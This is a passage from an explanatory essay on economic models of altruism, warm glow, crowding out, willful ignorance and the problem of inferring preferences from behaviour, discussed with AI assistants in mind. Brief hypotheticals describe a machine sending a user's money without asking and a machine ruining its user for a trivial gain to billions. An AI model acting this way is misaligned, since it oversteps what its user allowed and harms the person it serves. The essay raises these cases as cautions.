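Fehr and Schmidt chose a mix of α and β values that fitted ultimatum games, then checked it against other games. In the public goods game where each token returns half a token to its contributor, players with a β above 0.5 will contribute if everyone else does, but a single player with a lower β is enough to ruin cooperation. They assumed that 40 percent of people had a β of 0.6 and everyone else was below the threshold. The chance that four random players are all above it is 0.4⁴, or less than 3 percent, so nearly everyone should contribute nothing. In the experiments they reviewed, 73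 percent of players contributed nothing. When players could pay to punish one another, the same mix implied that about 61 percent of groups could sustain full cooperation, and roughly 80 percent of players did cooperate fully. Fehr and Schmidt call the test crude, but few models this simple account for both cooperation and its breakdown.

Fehr and Schmidt's model does worst in the dictator game. It implies that 40 percent of people give half and 60 percent give nothing. In one experiment they cite, about 20 percent gave half, 20 percent gave nothing and the other 60 percent gave something in between. They accept that this prediction is wrong, and suggest letting the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the gap. For example, suppose a person has 10 dollars to divide and the penalty is the gap squared, divided by 24. Keeping everything is then worth 5.83, giving half is worth 5 and giving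 2 dollars is worth 6.50, the most of any option. Fehr and Schmidt also leave out any concern about inequality between two other people, and people who enjoy being ahead, although they believe such people exist.

The economics writer Jason Collins shows that their model is equivalent to a pair of altruism weights. Someone who is ahead puts a weight of β on the other's money and 1 − β on their own, so λ is β/(1 − β). Someone who is behind has a λ of −α/(1 + α), which is negative. A β of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1, the threshold at which the linear giver began to give.

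In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin keep the two weights but don't require the weight a person puts on the other's money when behind to be negative. They call this weight σ and the weight when ahead ρ, and the rest of the weight goes on the person's own money. This makes little difference in the 10-dollar example, because a giver with ρ above 0.5 and σ below 0.5 gives exactly half. The two models make different predictions about someone who would end up behind. Half of the undergraduates in an experiment described earlier preferred 375 for themselves and 750 for another person to 400 each. Nobody in Fehr and Schmidt's model would choose this, because it means both losing money and falling behind, but anyone with σ above 1/15 would. In their own experiments, Charness and Rabin found people more willing to sacrifice money to raise everyone's payoffs,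 especially the lowest, than to reduce differences.

Collins works through an example in which a high σ has an odd consequence. Linda can invest 10 dollars with Marco, who turns them into 30 and then either splits the money equally or keeps it all. Linda's ρ is 2/3 and her σ is 1/3. If she doesn't invest, she has 10 dollars and he has nothing, which is worth only 3.33 to her. If he splits the money, the outcome is worth 15. If he keeps it all, the outcome is still worth 10, because he is 30 dollars richer and she cares about him. Linda would therefore rather have Marco keep all the money than not invest. Few real investors are like this, because they would resent what he did.

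### Responding to kindness and unkindness

Resentment depends on what people think others intended, and formulas that contain only final amounts have no place for it. Matthew Rabin proposed one that does in 1993:

utility = own payoff + (how kind I think you are to me) × (1 + how kind I am to you)

Kindness is positive if someone gives the other person more than a fair amount and negative if they give less. The fair amount is halfway between the most and the least they could have given without wasting anything. Suppose someone could have given you anything from 0 to 10 dollars, and you think they chose to give you 2. That is 3 less than the fair amount, and dividing by the range of 10 gives a kindness of −0.3. Being kind to them now lowers your utility, so you gain by being unkind in return. If they had given you 8, their kindness would be 0.3 and you would gain by being kind.

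A person can then respond differently to the same offer. An offer of 2 dollars out of 10 is unkind from someone who could have offered 5, but kind from someone whose only alternative was to offer nothing. An inequality-averse person would respond to both the same way, since the final amounts are the same. Charness and Rabin found that people become less willing to make sacrifices for those who won't make any themselves, and sometimes punish unfairness.

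In the 10-dollar example, however, the recipient makes no decision and so cannot be kind or unkind. The second part of the formula is therefore zero, and the giver keeps everything. Reciprocity alone cannot explain why dictators give. It is also hard to use, because a person's utility depends on their beliefs about other people's intentions as well as on what happens. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter but left them out, partly because Rabin's model covers only two-person games and they wanted to study markets and larger groups.

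### Acting as everyone should

The agent in Alger and Weibull's evolutionary model follows a different principle, close to Immanuel Kant's idea of acting only on rules that one could want everybody to follow:

utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff given what the partner does + κ × own payoff if the partner did the same

In the 10-dollar example, suppose that a coin toss decides who is the giver and that both people choose beforehand how much they would give. My gift, g, determines what I keep when I am the giver. It would also determine what I get as the recipient if my partner followed the same rule. Leaving out the terms my choice can't affect, I maximise ln(10 − g) + κ ln g. This is the altruist's formula with κ in place of λ, so a κ of 0.25 again produces a gift of 2 dollars, and no dictator experiment can distinguish the two.

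The altruist and the Kantian behave differently when the result depends on what both people do. Suppose two flatmates want to move a sofa that neither can lift alone. The effort of lifting reduces each person's utility by 1, and having the sofa moved raises it by 3. If one refuses to help, an altruist with any λ won't lift either, because lifting alone would help nobody. For the Kantian, lifting is worth 3κ − 1, as helping was in the earlier example, so anyone with a κ above one-third lifts anyway. The effort is wasted, but the reasoning resembles how some people think about voting. Researchers have also trained language models on the Kantian formula.

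### Warm glow and a one-dollar tax

In all the formulas so far except Rabin's and the Kantian one, people care only about who ends up with what. Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, added a term for warm glow. In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990) he lists social pressure, guilt, sympathy and the desire for a warm glow among the possible motives. With logarithms, the formula is:

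utility = ln(what I keep) + λ ln(what the recipient has in total) + w ln(what I gave)

For a pure altruist w is 0, for a pure warm-glow giver λ is 0, and for an impure altruist both are nonzero. When the recipient starts with nothing, the recipient's total equals the gift, so a pure altruist with a λ of 0.25 and a warm-glow giver with a w of 0.25 both give 2 dollars.

Now tax the giver 1 dollar and hand it to the recipient before the giver decides. The giver has 9 dollars and the recipient has 1. The pure altruist still wants the recipient to have a quarter of what the giver keeps, so gives 1 dollar, leaving 8 and 2 as before. The warm-glow giver ignores the recipient's dollar and gives a fifth of the remaining 9, which is 1.80. The other models can take the same test:

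| Model | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Recipient's total after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pure altruist, λ = 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Kantian, κ = 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.6 | 5.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| Impure altruist, λ = 0.125 and w = 0.125 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Warm-glow giver, w = 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.80 |

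Economists call the fall in giving "crowding out". It is complete, or 100 percent, for the pure altruist, whose gift falls by the full amount of the tax, and 20 percent for the warm-glow giver. If a machine acting on the giver's behalf sent the recipient 2 dollars from the giver's account without asking, the pure altruist would have exactly what they wanted, but the warm-glow giver would be 2 dollars poorer and still want to give 1.60.

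### What crowding-out experiments have found

In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) had 108 economics students play a public goods game in groups of three, with seven tokens each. In some groups, a tax required each player to contribute at least two tokens. If crowding out had been complete, total contributions would have been the same with or without the tax. Players in the taxed groups contributed 0.57 tokens more on average, so crowding out was 71.5 percent.

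Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, objected that players' choices in such a game also depend on what they expect from one another. They instead used a dictator game with a design very close to the one-dollar tax. Some students started with 18 dollars and a recipient with 2, while others started with 15 and a recipient with 5. A pure altruist who would give at least 3 dollars in the first case should give exactly 3 less in the second. On average, lower giving offset 73.7 percent of the transfer, and the shortfall from a full offset was only just statistically significant. The many students who split the money equally behaved as pure altruists would, giving 8 dollars in the first case and 5 in the second.

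Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, repeated this with the same amounts and a charity as the recipient. They described identical payoffs in two ways. When they told participants only how much each side started with, crowding out was close to zero. When they said that 20 dollars belonged to the participant and that a tax had sent part of it to the charity, crowding out was nearly 100 percent.

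None of the formulas contains a term for the word "tax", but warm glow could explain the result if people who hear that word count the taxed money as part of their own gift. In the 10-dollar example, a warm-glow giver who did this would maximise ln(9 − g) + 0.25 ln(1 + g), as the pure altruist does after the tax. So complete crowding out does not prove pure altruism unless the experimenter also knows what people count as their own gift.

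Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie point out in *Why Do People Give?* (2017) that partial crowding out is ambiguous too. A pure warm-glow giver who gives away 80 percent of their income will cut their gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax, and may look mostly altruistic. They therefore measured crowding out twice, once when others had given little and once when others had given a lot. An extra dollar does less for a recipient who already has more, so more of any remaining gift must come from warm glow. For the impure altruist in the table, crowding out is 50 percent when the recipient starts with nothing. If the recipient already had 20 dollars from someone else, the same person would give 1.17 dollars before the tax and 1.04 after it, so crowding out would be only about 12 percent.

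Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had just had a serious fire. The student had 40 or 46 dollars and could give any part of it towards books for the child, on top of a fixed donation from a foundation. Nobody else gave the children books, so the student controlled the total. Crowding out was 97 percent when the foundation gave little and 82 percent when it gave a lot. Impure altruism predicts this drop, although the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.07). The researchers also fitted a formula to each student's choices and classed 44 percent as pure altruists, 39 percent as impure altruists and 9 percent as pure warm-glow givers.

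For the average student, they estimated a weight of 0.594 on the child's total and 0.021 on the act of giving, which leaves 0.385 for the student's own spending. Dividing 0.594 by 0.385 gives a λ of about 1.5. A λ above 1 means caring more about a stranger's child than about oneself, which hardly anyone does. The figure is high because the formula treats 40 dollars as everything the student has and the books as everything the child has, the same problem that made the gift of 2 dollars hard to interpret.

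*Measuring strength of altruistic motives* (Chan, Knowles and colleagues, 2024) found much more warm glow using a different design. The researchers gave each of 357 online participants 100 points, worth one pound, and asked how much they would donate to a charity. They promised to top up the charity's total to 100 points whatever the participant did, so a pure altruist towards the charity had no reason to give. They then offered a surprise second chance to donate, this time without the top-up. They classed the 36 percent who gave only at the first stage as warm-glow givers, the 9 percent who gave only at the second as pure altruists, and the 48 percent who gave at both as impure altruists.

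The 36 percent is probably too high. Of the roughly 130 people in that group, 83 had given away all their points at the first stage, so at the second stage they had no way to show any concern they had for the charity's total. Some may also have wanted to save the researchers money, which would be altruism towards somebody else.

Crowding out is much smaller outside the laboratory. In the meta-analysis *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that about two-thirds of earlier estimates showed lower donations where government support was higher. In the experiments they pooled, each extra compulsory dollar reduced voluntary giving by 64 cents on average, while Bolton and Katok cite field estimates of 5 to 28 percent. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that there is hardly any evidence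 of crowding out beyond the laboratory. ERNOP (2026), a European network of philanthropy researchers, reports that donations are not linked to the level of public spending.

This doesn't prove that real donors give mainly for the warm glow. Donors often don't know how much the government has given, and a pure altruist who doesn't know about a grant has no reason to give less. Those who do know may take a large grant as a sign that the cause deserves support, as Bolton and Katok suggest. Charities can also change how hard they raise funds when public money arrives. Laboratory experiments remove most of these complications, and their results favour a mixture of altruism and warm glow, in proportions that vary from person to person and with how the experimenter describes the choice.

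## Why one fixed weight on other people does not fit

If a donor counts one stranger's well-being at a hundredth of their own, a single altruism weight implies that they count a million strangers' well-being at ten thousand times their own. Hardly anyone's concern for others grows in proportion to the number of people. It also changes with details of the situation that don't affect who gets what.

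### The dilemma of the two weights

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano presents the first difficulty as a dilemma. Suppose someone keeps a dollar that would have done a thousand times more good for a poor stranger. If they maximise a weighted sum of their own well-being and everyone else's, the weight λ they put on the stranger's well-being must be below 1/1,000.

Suppose someone gives every other person just under 1/1,000 of the weight they give themselves. There are about eight billion other people, so together they outweigh this person about eight million times over. An 80-year life lasts about 42 million minutes, and an eight-millionth of that is a little over five minutes. By this weighting, a person who seems extremely selfish should give up their entire life if everyone else would get six more pleasant minutes. Christiano notes that such people would become radically more altruistic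 if they ever gained great power, which is not what usually happens with powerful people.

A much lower λ avoids this result but rules out charity. Someone who puts as much weight on themselves as on everyone else combined has a λ of one in eight billion, and would refuse to give away a dollar even if it did a billion times more good elsewhere. Yet most people in the Charities Aid Foundation's survey had given something in the past year.

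Nobody will have to choose between their own life and six minutes for all humanity. But suppose a machine inferred a λ of 1/1,000 from a user's small donations and could later affect billions of people. It would then ruin the user if doing so brought a trivial gain to everyone else.

A fixed weight also has trouble explaining the size of ordinary gifts. Suppose a donor earns $50,000, their well-being rises with the logarithm of their income, and a dollar does 100 times as much good for a poor stranger as for them. Suppose also that there are too many poor strangers for the donor's gifts to noticeably reduce the need. With a λ of 0.0099, the donor gives nothing. With a λ of 0.0101 they give about $500, or 1 percent of their income, and with a λ of 0.02 they give $25,000. A fixed weight produces a modest gift only if it is just above the point where giving begins, and it would be a strange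 coincidence if so many donors had weights in that narrow range.

Counting humanity as a single unit does not help. Someone who cares half about themselves and half about the rest of the world as a whole still has a λ of one in eight billion for each stranger, and so gives nothing.

### Adding an option to take

A fixed weight also fails to explain behaviour in two-player games over a few dollars. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave two students $5 each and gave one of them, the dictator, another $5. When dictators could only keep the extra $5 or pass some of it on, 71 percent passed something on. When other dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, only 35 percent gave. Among those who could take up to $5, 10 percent gave, and the median dictator took $4.50.

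Every gift that was possible before was still possible, so under the standard formulas that depend only on final amounts, someone who would rather give a dollar than keep it should still give it. Nicholas Bardsley had already found the same effect in a game where dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two.

List's basic game had only 24 dictators, but other researchers have since repeated it. In *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) ran it online with 881 Danish adults. In some versions, both players first earned equal amounts by counting coloured squares, in case dictators had been unsure whose money it was. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) tested Czech students, and in some versions let recipients decide whether to enter the game, much as people in need decide whether to ask for help.

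| Experiment | Share giving when dictators could only give | Share giving when they could also take |
|---|---|---|
| List, taking up to $1 | 71% | 35% |
| List, taking up to $5 | 71% | 10% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, unearned money | 74% | 34% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, earned money | 71% | 36% |
| Abraham and Krčál, recipients entered at random | 64% | 42% |
| Abraham and Krčál, recipients chose to enter | 50% | 43% |

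The small drop in the last row may mean that people respond more steadily to a real request for help. But the four Czech versions had only 144 dictators in total, and the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

Warm glow can explain part of the effect if people measure a gift against the most selfish option they had. The warm-glow giver from the one-dollar tax example gives $2 out of $10 if they can only give. If they can also take $1, and count leaving that dollar alone as a gift of $1, they give $1.20. If they can take up to $5, they take $2 and feel they have given $3. The giver's tastes are the same in all three cases, but an observer who saw only the last decision would call them a taker.

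### Avoiding the facts and avoiding the request

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, had dictators choose between option A, which paid the dictator $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid each of them $5. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74 percent chose B. They gave up $1 to give the other player $4 more, which implies a λ of at least 1/4.

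Another group of dictators saw only their own payoffs. They knew there was an even chance that the other player's $1 and $5 were swapped, in which case A was better for both players. They could click a button to find out for free.

For a dictator with a fixed λ, clicking and then choosing the better option is worth 5.5 + 5λ on average, while choosing A without looking is worth 6 + 3λ. Clicking is better whenever λ is above 1/4, so everyone who would have chosen B in the first version, about 74 percent, should click. Only 56 percent did. Of the 44 percent who stayed ignorant, 86 percent chose A.

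The excuse that ignorance gives them is called "moral wiggle room." *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the result in a double-blind experiment. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that 45 percent of 3,332 participants in 14 studies stayed ignorant, although the share in individual studies ranged from 16 to 73 percent.

Some people will even pay to avoid being asked to share. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes gave dictators $10 to divide but let them take $9 and leave instead, in which case the recipient would never hear about the game. About a third took the $9. No λ, positive or negative, can explain this, because a dictator who stayed and kept all $10 would have had a dollar more and the recipient would still have had nothing.

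The same thing happens when fundraisers go door to door. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) left flyers at some homes announcing when a fundraiser would call. The share of households that opened the door fell by 9 to 25 percent, and when the flyer included a "do not disturb" checkbox, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent. *It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* uses the term "reluctant altruists" for people who want to look generous, to others and to themselves, without having to pay for it.

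Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, attribute only 14 to 34 percent of people's failure to click to concern for their self-image, based on six studies with 6,421 participants in total. To test this explanation, they gave the dictator's payoff to a third person, so dictators had no selfish choice to excuse. Even then, 41 to 56 percent didn't look, compared with 62 to 73 percent in the usual version. In one study, they made people choose explicitly between looking and not looking before continuing, and ignorance fell from 65 percent to 21 percent.

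tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, followed 878 people through several such decisions. When their own money was at stake, 23 percent stayed ignorant, and when they were dividing money between two charities, 20 percent did. A strategic excuse-maker should be generous when the facts are in plain view, selfish when they are hidden, and ignorant only when their own money is involved. Only 21 percent of those who stayed ignorant about their own trade-off fitted this description. About a third also ignored the facts when one option was simply better than the other, which looks more like inattention.

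### Large numbers and single faces

In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people put a fixed weight on each bird, the third group should have offered far more than the first, at least until people ran short of money.

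This result, usually called scope neglect, is hard to interpret. The survey also described the three numbers as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" of the bird population, so someone who thought in percentages would have seen little difference. Respondents also didn't have to pay anything. Richard Carson's 1997 review found that in most surveys of this type, people are willing to pay more for a larger benefit, but seldom in proportion to its size.

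The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one person with a name and a face than to many people described by statistics. In a 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, participants could donate part of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. A third group read about both and gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have reduced giving to Rokia.

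Later studies have found this effect to be small or absent. When Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled 41 tests in 2016, the average correlation between having an identified victim and giving more was just 0.05. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman repeated the 2007 experiment with 1,004 Americans and found no effect. An AI that assumed its user would always favour a named child over a crowd would therefore be relying on weak evidence. The evidence for the failure to scale up with numbers is stronger.

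### What people may be doing instead

One possibility is that people care how their choices make them look, to others or to themselves. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* describes a model in which a person benefits directly from helping and also from what the choice reveals about their character. Refusing to give reveals something unpleasant, but taking $9 and leaving quietly reveals less, and so does choosing A without looking.

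Spiekermann reports direct evidence of such concern from a game played by 701 readers of a German newspaper. Dictators had either 1,000 or 3,000 euros. Among those with 3,000, 2.6 percent gave exactly 500 when recipients would learn how much the dictator had, compared with 7.6 percent when recipients would not, apparently hoping to pass for someone sharing 1,000 equally. The effect is real but small, like the one Exley and Kessler found.

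List favours an explanation based on social norms. When an experimenter hands people money and asks whether they would like to share it, they are practically obliged to give some. When they may also take money, giving nothing is a decent thing to do. Abraham and Krčál asked dictators what they thought the recipient expected. The average answer was a gain of about one euro in the ordinary game and a loss of about 70 cents when taking was allowed. Spiekermann suggests that some people who don't click also follow a norm, one that requires generosity only when they know that being selfish will hurt someone. If so, they sincerely care about fairness, but their concern doesn't extend to finding out whether being selfish would hurt anyone.

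*Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* discusses a study in which an actor gave people casino chips without telling them they were in an experiment. None of the 60 people shared any chips with a second actor nearby. The post warns against making too much of one study in one population, but suggests that much of the giving in laboratories depends on people knowing what sort of study they are in.

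People also tend to choose the norm that suits them. In an experiment by James Konow, which Spiekermann describes, pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes but received different, arbitrary rates of pay. The better-paid person then divided their joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average. Afterwards, the same people divided money between two strangers in the same position, with nothing to gain, and 39 percent of those whose choices Konow could interpret still favoured the better-paid stranger. People who had not first divided earnings of their own split the money equally.

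Christiano's own answer to the dilemma is that people treat charity as a contribution to a shared project. They want to see a world without extreme poverty and put in a little, as they might for a local park, even though their contribution is too small to make a noticeable difference. This explains why people talk about "doing their part" and feel guilty when they don't. It also explains the bird survey, since a person's fair share of a project need not grow with the number of birds. But if people saw poverty this way, one might expect them to press harder for binding agreements on foreign aid, as they have for agreements on pollution. Rich countries have only an unenforced aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

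A simpler idea is that people keep separate mental budgets. Someone might set aside 1 percent of their income for good causes and, within that budget, care about strangers a great deal. This fits the modest gifts that a fixed weight had trouble explaining. It also implies that the person will readily move money from one charity to another but not from holidays to charity. It explains taking games less well, because the budget would have to vanish as soon as the experimenter mentioned taking.

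The oldest of these ideas is the distinction in Sen's *Rational Fools* between sympathy and commitment. In Sen's example, it is sympathy if knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel worse, and commitment if it doesn't but you think the torture is wrong and are prepared to do something about it. Sen thought that acting from commitment means choosing against your own preferences. Schmidtz, in *Reasons for Altruism*, is not sure about this, but agrees that a commitment is at least a different kind of preference. He makes a similar distinction between concern, which is about how life is treating people, and respect, which is about how we treat them. Someone may refuse to violate other people's rights but have no interest in their welfare, or want to feed the poor and have no qualms about stealing to do it.

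No fixed weight can represent respect. Suppose a dollar is worth the same to two people. If one of them refuses to take a dollar from the other, that implies a λ of at least 1. But if the same person also refuses to give a dollar that the experimenter would double, that implies a λ of at most 1/2. Both choices make sense for someone who thinks that taking is wrong and giving is optional. List's results are close to this pattern. When both players had earned their money by sorting mail, 66 percent of dictators neither gave nor took, although they could have taken up to $5. When the money was unearned, most dictators took some.

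These explanations can all be true of the same person. Commitment fits the untouched earnings well, and norms fit the taking games. Donations are modest, which suggests that people set a budget or give what they see as a fair share. Image concerns explain why people pay to leave, and inattention explains much of the ignorance.

### Is ignoring the number of victims a mistake?

Suppose a user tells an AI assistant to give $80 to a bird charity, and would have given about the same whether the donation saved 2,000 birds or 200,000. The assistant has to decide whether the user has made a mistake about the numbers or does not care how many birds are saved.

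There is a good case that giving so little weight to the number of birds is a mistake. Each person in the bird survey saw only one number and had no easy way to tell whether it was large, so nobody was asked whether an extra 198,000 birds were worth only eight dollars. If two charities had offered to save 2,000 and 200,000 birds for the same $80, it is hard to imagine anyone choosing the first. Lucius Caviola and colleagues found something similar in 2014. People who saw one charity at a time favoured low administrative costs, but those who compared charities side by side paid more attention to how many lives the money would save. In Exley and Kessler's experiments, 97 percent of people chose the option that was better for both recipients when they could see that it was. If people choose the better outcome whenever they can see it, an assistant that copied the choices they make when they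 can't would be copying a limit on their attention, much like the machine that concluded the chess player wanted to lose.

One reason to respect people's insensitivity to numbers, rather than correct it, is that the correction has no clear stopping point. If someone pays $80 to save 2,000 birds and each bird counts equally, they should pay $8,000 to save 200,000. With enough birds, or enough people, they should give up everything they have, which is where the dilemma of the two weights began. Someone who follows this reasoning and still declines has not made an arithmetic error. They may think of $80 as their share, or as what they can spare. People also don't call it an error when a parent spends more on one child than on a thousand strangers, so a large difference in concern is not a mistake merely because the group that gets less is larger.

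How people respond when shown the inconsistency partly supports both interpretations. Small and colleagues told some participants about the identifiable victim effect before asking for donations. These participants gave more consistently, but only because they gave less to the girl, not because they gave more to the larger group. The 2023 replication found no such change, which is unsurprising because it didn't find the effect in the first place.

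In a technique called unit asking, researchers make the numbers explicit by asking people how much they would give to help one person, and then the whole group. Maier, Caviola and two colleagues tested it in four studies with 2,045 people in 2023. It produced a one-off increase in donations, but people still did not offer more for larger groups, even when the researchers increased the number to be helped step by step until it reached the total.

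So people seem willing to correct where their money goes but not how much they give. An assistant could reasonably tell a user that another charity would save a hundred times as many birds for the same $80, and expect many users to switch. It should not conclude that the user really wants to spend $8,000. Switching would be a mistake for a user who has promised to support a particular child or a local shelter, so the assistant would have to ask whether the user has made such a promise.

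How an assistant asks will affect the user's answer. Grossman and Hua report that the share of people who stay ignorant falls sharply when seeing the facts is the default, and that even small changes in the wording of the question can matter a good deal. An assistant that always shows the number of victims will find its user more generous than one that shows it only when the user clicks a button, so neither can treat the generosity it observes as a direct measure of how much the user cares.

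## Telling concern for others apart from mistakes

A selfish player in a dictator game should give nothing. Since the minimum gift is zero, a selfish player who misreads the screen or presses the wrong key can only err by giving money. Mistakes can therefore look like generosity, and an AI that learns about people from their choices needs a way to tell the two apart. A user who gave on purpose may want help giving more, but one who gave by accident may want the money back.

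### The Boltzmann choice model

The usual way to allow for mistakes is the Boltzmann choice model, which economists call the logit model. For a choice between options A and B, with overall utilities U(A) and U(B), it is:

probability of choosing A = exp(β × U(A)) / [exp(β × U(A)) + exp(β × U(B))]

Here exp is the exponential function and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. A person with a β of 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost never errs. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones. If β is 1, the person picks the worse option 27 percent of the time when it is worse by 1 unit, but less than 1 percent of the time when it is worse by 5 units.

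Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between keeping 10 dollars and splitting it evenly with another person, and splits it 40 percent of the time. If each dollar adds one unit of well-being, keeping is worth 10 and splitting is worth 5 + 5λ. A β of 1 and a λ of 0.92 fit the 40 percent, and describe someone who cares about the recipient almost as much as about themselves, so the two options are worth nearly the same to them. A β of 0.081 and a λ of 0 fit equally well, but describe someone who cares only about themselves and chooses very carelessly. Any combination in which β × (1 − λ) is 0.081 gives the same 40 percent, so observing this choice more times won't reveal λ.

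A different choice can. Offer the same people a choice between keeping 10 dollars and throwing 5 of them away:

| Chooser | λ | β | Splits the 10 dollars | Throws 5 dollars away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful altruist | 0.92 | 1 | 40% | 0.7% |
| Less careful, less altruistic | 0.5 | 0.16 | 40% | 31% |
| Careless egoist | 0 | 0.081 | 40% | 40% |
| Careless and spiteful | −1 | 0.041 | 40% | 45% |

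Throwing money away helps nobody, so only carelessness can explain it. An egoist throws money away as often as they split it, while a spiteful person throws it away more often than they split it, because then the recipient gets nothing. Whether someone is an altruist or an egoist matters to an assistant that finds a charity able to double a 5-dollar gift, because only the altruist would want to give.

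### How much giving is noise?

Carelessness alone could produce the average gift in real dictator games. Someone with no concern for others (a λ of 0) and a β of 0.25, choosing how many whole dollars out of 10 to give, would give 28 percent on average, the same as the players in Engel's synthesis. But they would give nothing 24 percent of the time, exactly half 7 percent of the time and everything 2 percent of the time. The real shares were 36, 17 and 5 percent. Random mistakes don't cluster at an equal split, and if Andreoni and Miller's students had been this careless, 98 percent of them would not have chosen so consistently.

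*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) estimated λ and β together. In groups of two or four, 32 students each played ten versions of a public goods game. In each version, they chose how many of 25 tokens to keep and how many to contribute to a common pot. Students earned 5 cents for each token they kept. Each token they contributed earned them 2 or 4 cents and earned every other group member between 2 and 12 cents.

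A selfish person should make fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more, but what others get should not affect how many they make. In pairs where the partner got 6 cents per token, students contributed 7.7 tokens on average when each token cost them 3 cents, and 11.7 when it cost them 1 cent. Mistakes alone could explain that difference. But when the cost stayed at 1 cent and the partner's gain rose from 2 cents to 12, average contributions rose from 6.7 tokens to 14.5, which requires some concern for the partner.

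Goeree and colleagues estimated a λ of 0.10 and, with money in cents, a β of about 0.05. With that β, even a completely selfish student would contribute about 9.6 of the 25 tokens on average when each cost 1 cent. When a token cost 1 cent and gave the partner 2 cents, at least half the students contributed five or more tokens. An observer who ignored mistakes would infer that each of those students had a λ of at least 0.5.

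Apparent malice can also be noise. When Goeree and colleagues estimated a separate λ for each student, six were negative, but only one of these was clearly different from zero.

Experimenters can approximate the throwing-away test by replacing the other players with computers, so that contributions help nobody. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants still showed confusion about the payoffs, and attributes most apparent altruism in these games to selfish people learning the rules.

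Wang and colleagues (2024) disagreed, having made participants pass a quiz before playing and found that only 2.5 to 4 percent misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that in one of the two experiments, 74 percent of those who passed the quiz did not recognise that the contribution that earns a player the most is the same whatever others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that Wang and colleagues could not show that the quiz had removed the confusion, because they had no comparison group with less instruction. Contributions to a common pot are therefore weaker evidence of altruism than gifts in a dictator game, where there is much less to misunderstand.

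The Boltzmann model also assumes that mistakes depend only on how much better one option is than the other. But Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, found mistakes that lean towards generosity. In the experiment, 300 students chose repeatedly between taking one sum for themselves and giving another sum to someone else. Half saw plain amounts, and the other half saw the amounts as additions, such as 3.52 + 1.14 euros.

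The harder arithmetic made students respond less to the amounts, as a lower β would. It also made them more generous, and they took the money 42.9 percent of the time, compared with 45.2 percent for the students who saw plain amounts. An observer who estimated λ from the point where students were equally likely to take and to give would get 0.53 for the group with the additions and 0.47 for the other. When the same students only had to say whether one number was larger than half of another, the additions shifted their answers in the same direction. So the extra generosity probably came from how people perceive numbers. The shift is small, but an observer whose model left it out would mistake it for altruism.

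### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

The throwing-away test cannot distinguish the careful altruist from someone who wants everyone to be poorer but usually picks the option they like less. To model this second person, we put a minus sign in front of the altruist's utility function and change β from 1 to −1. The two minus signs cancel, so the model predicts the same behaviour for both people in every possible choice.

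Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and limitations. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour. The planner can ignore the reward function and simply list the actions.

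When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Every explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Some absurd explanations come very close to this minimum because they add only a line or two to that description. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.

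A sensible explanation is more complex, because it has to specify details such as how far an irrelevant number can sway what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less when they buy wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also gives an opposite explanation that is equally simple, since the change takes only two minus signs. So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd explanations over the sensible one, and does not distinguish the sensible one from its opposite.

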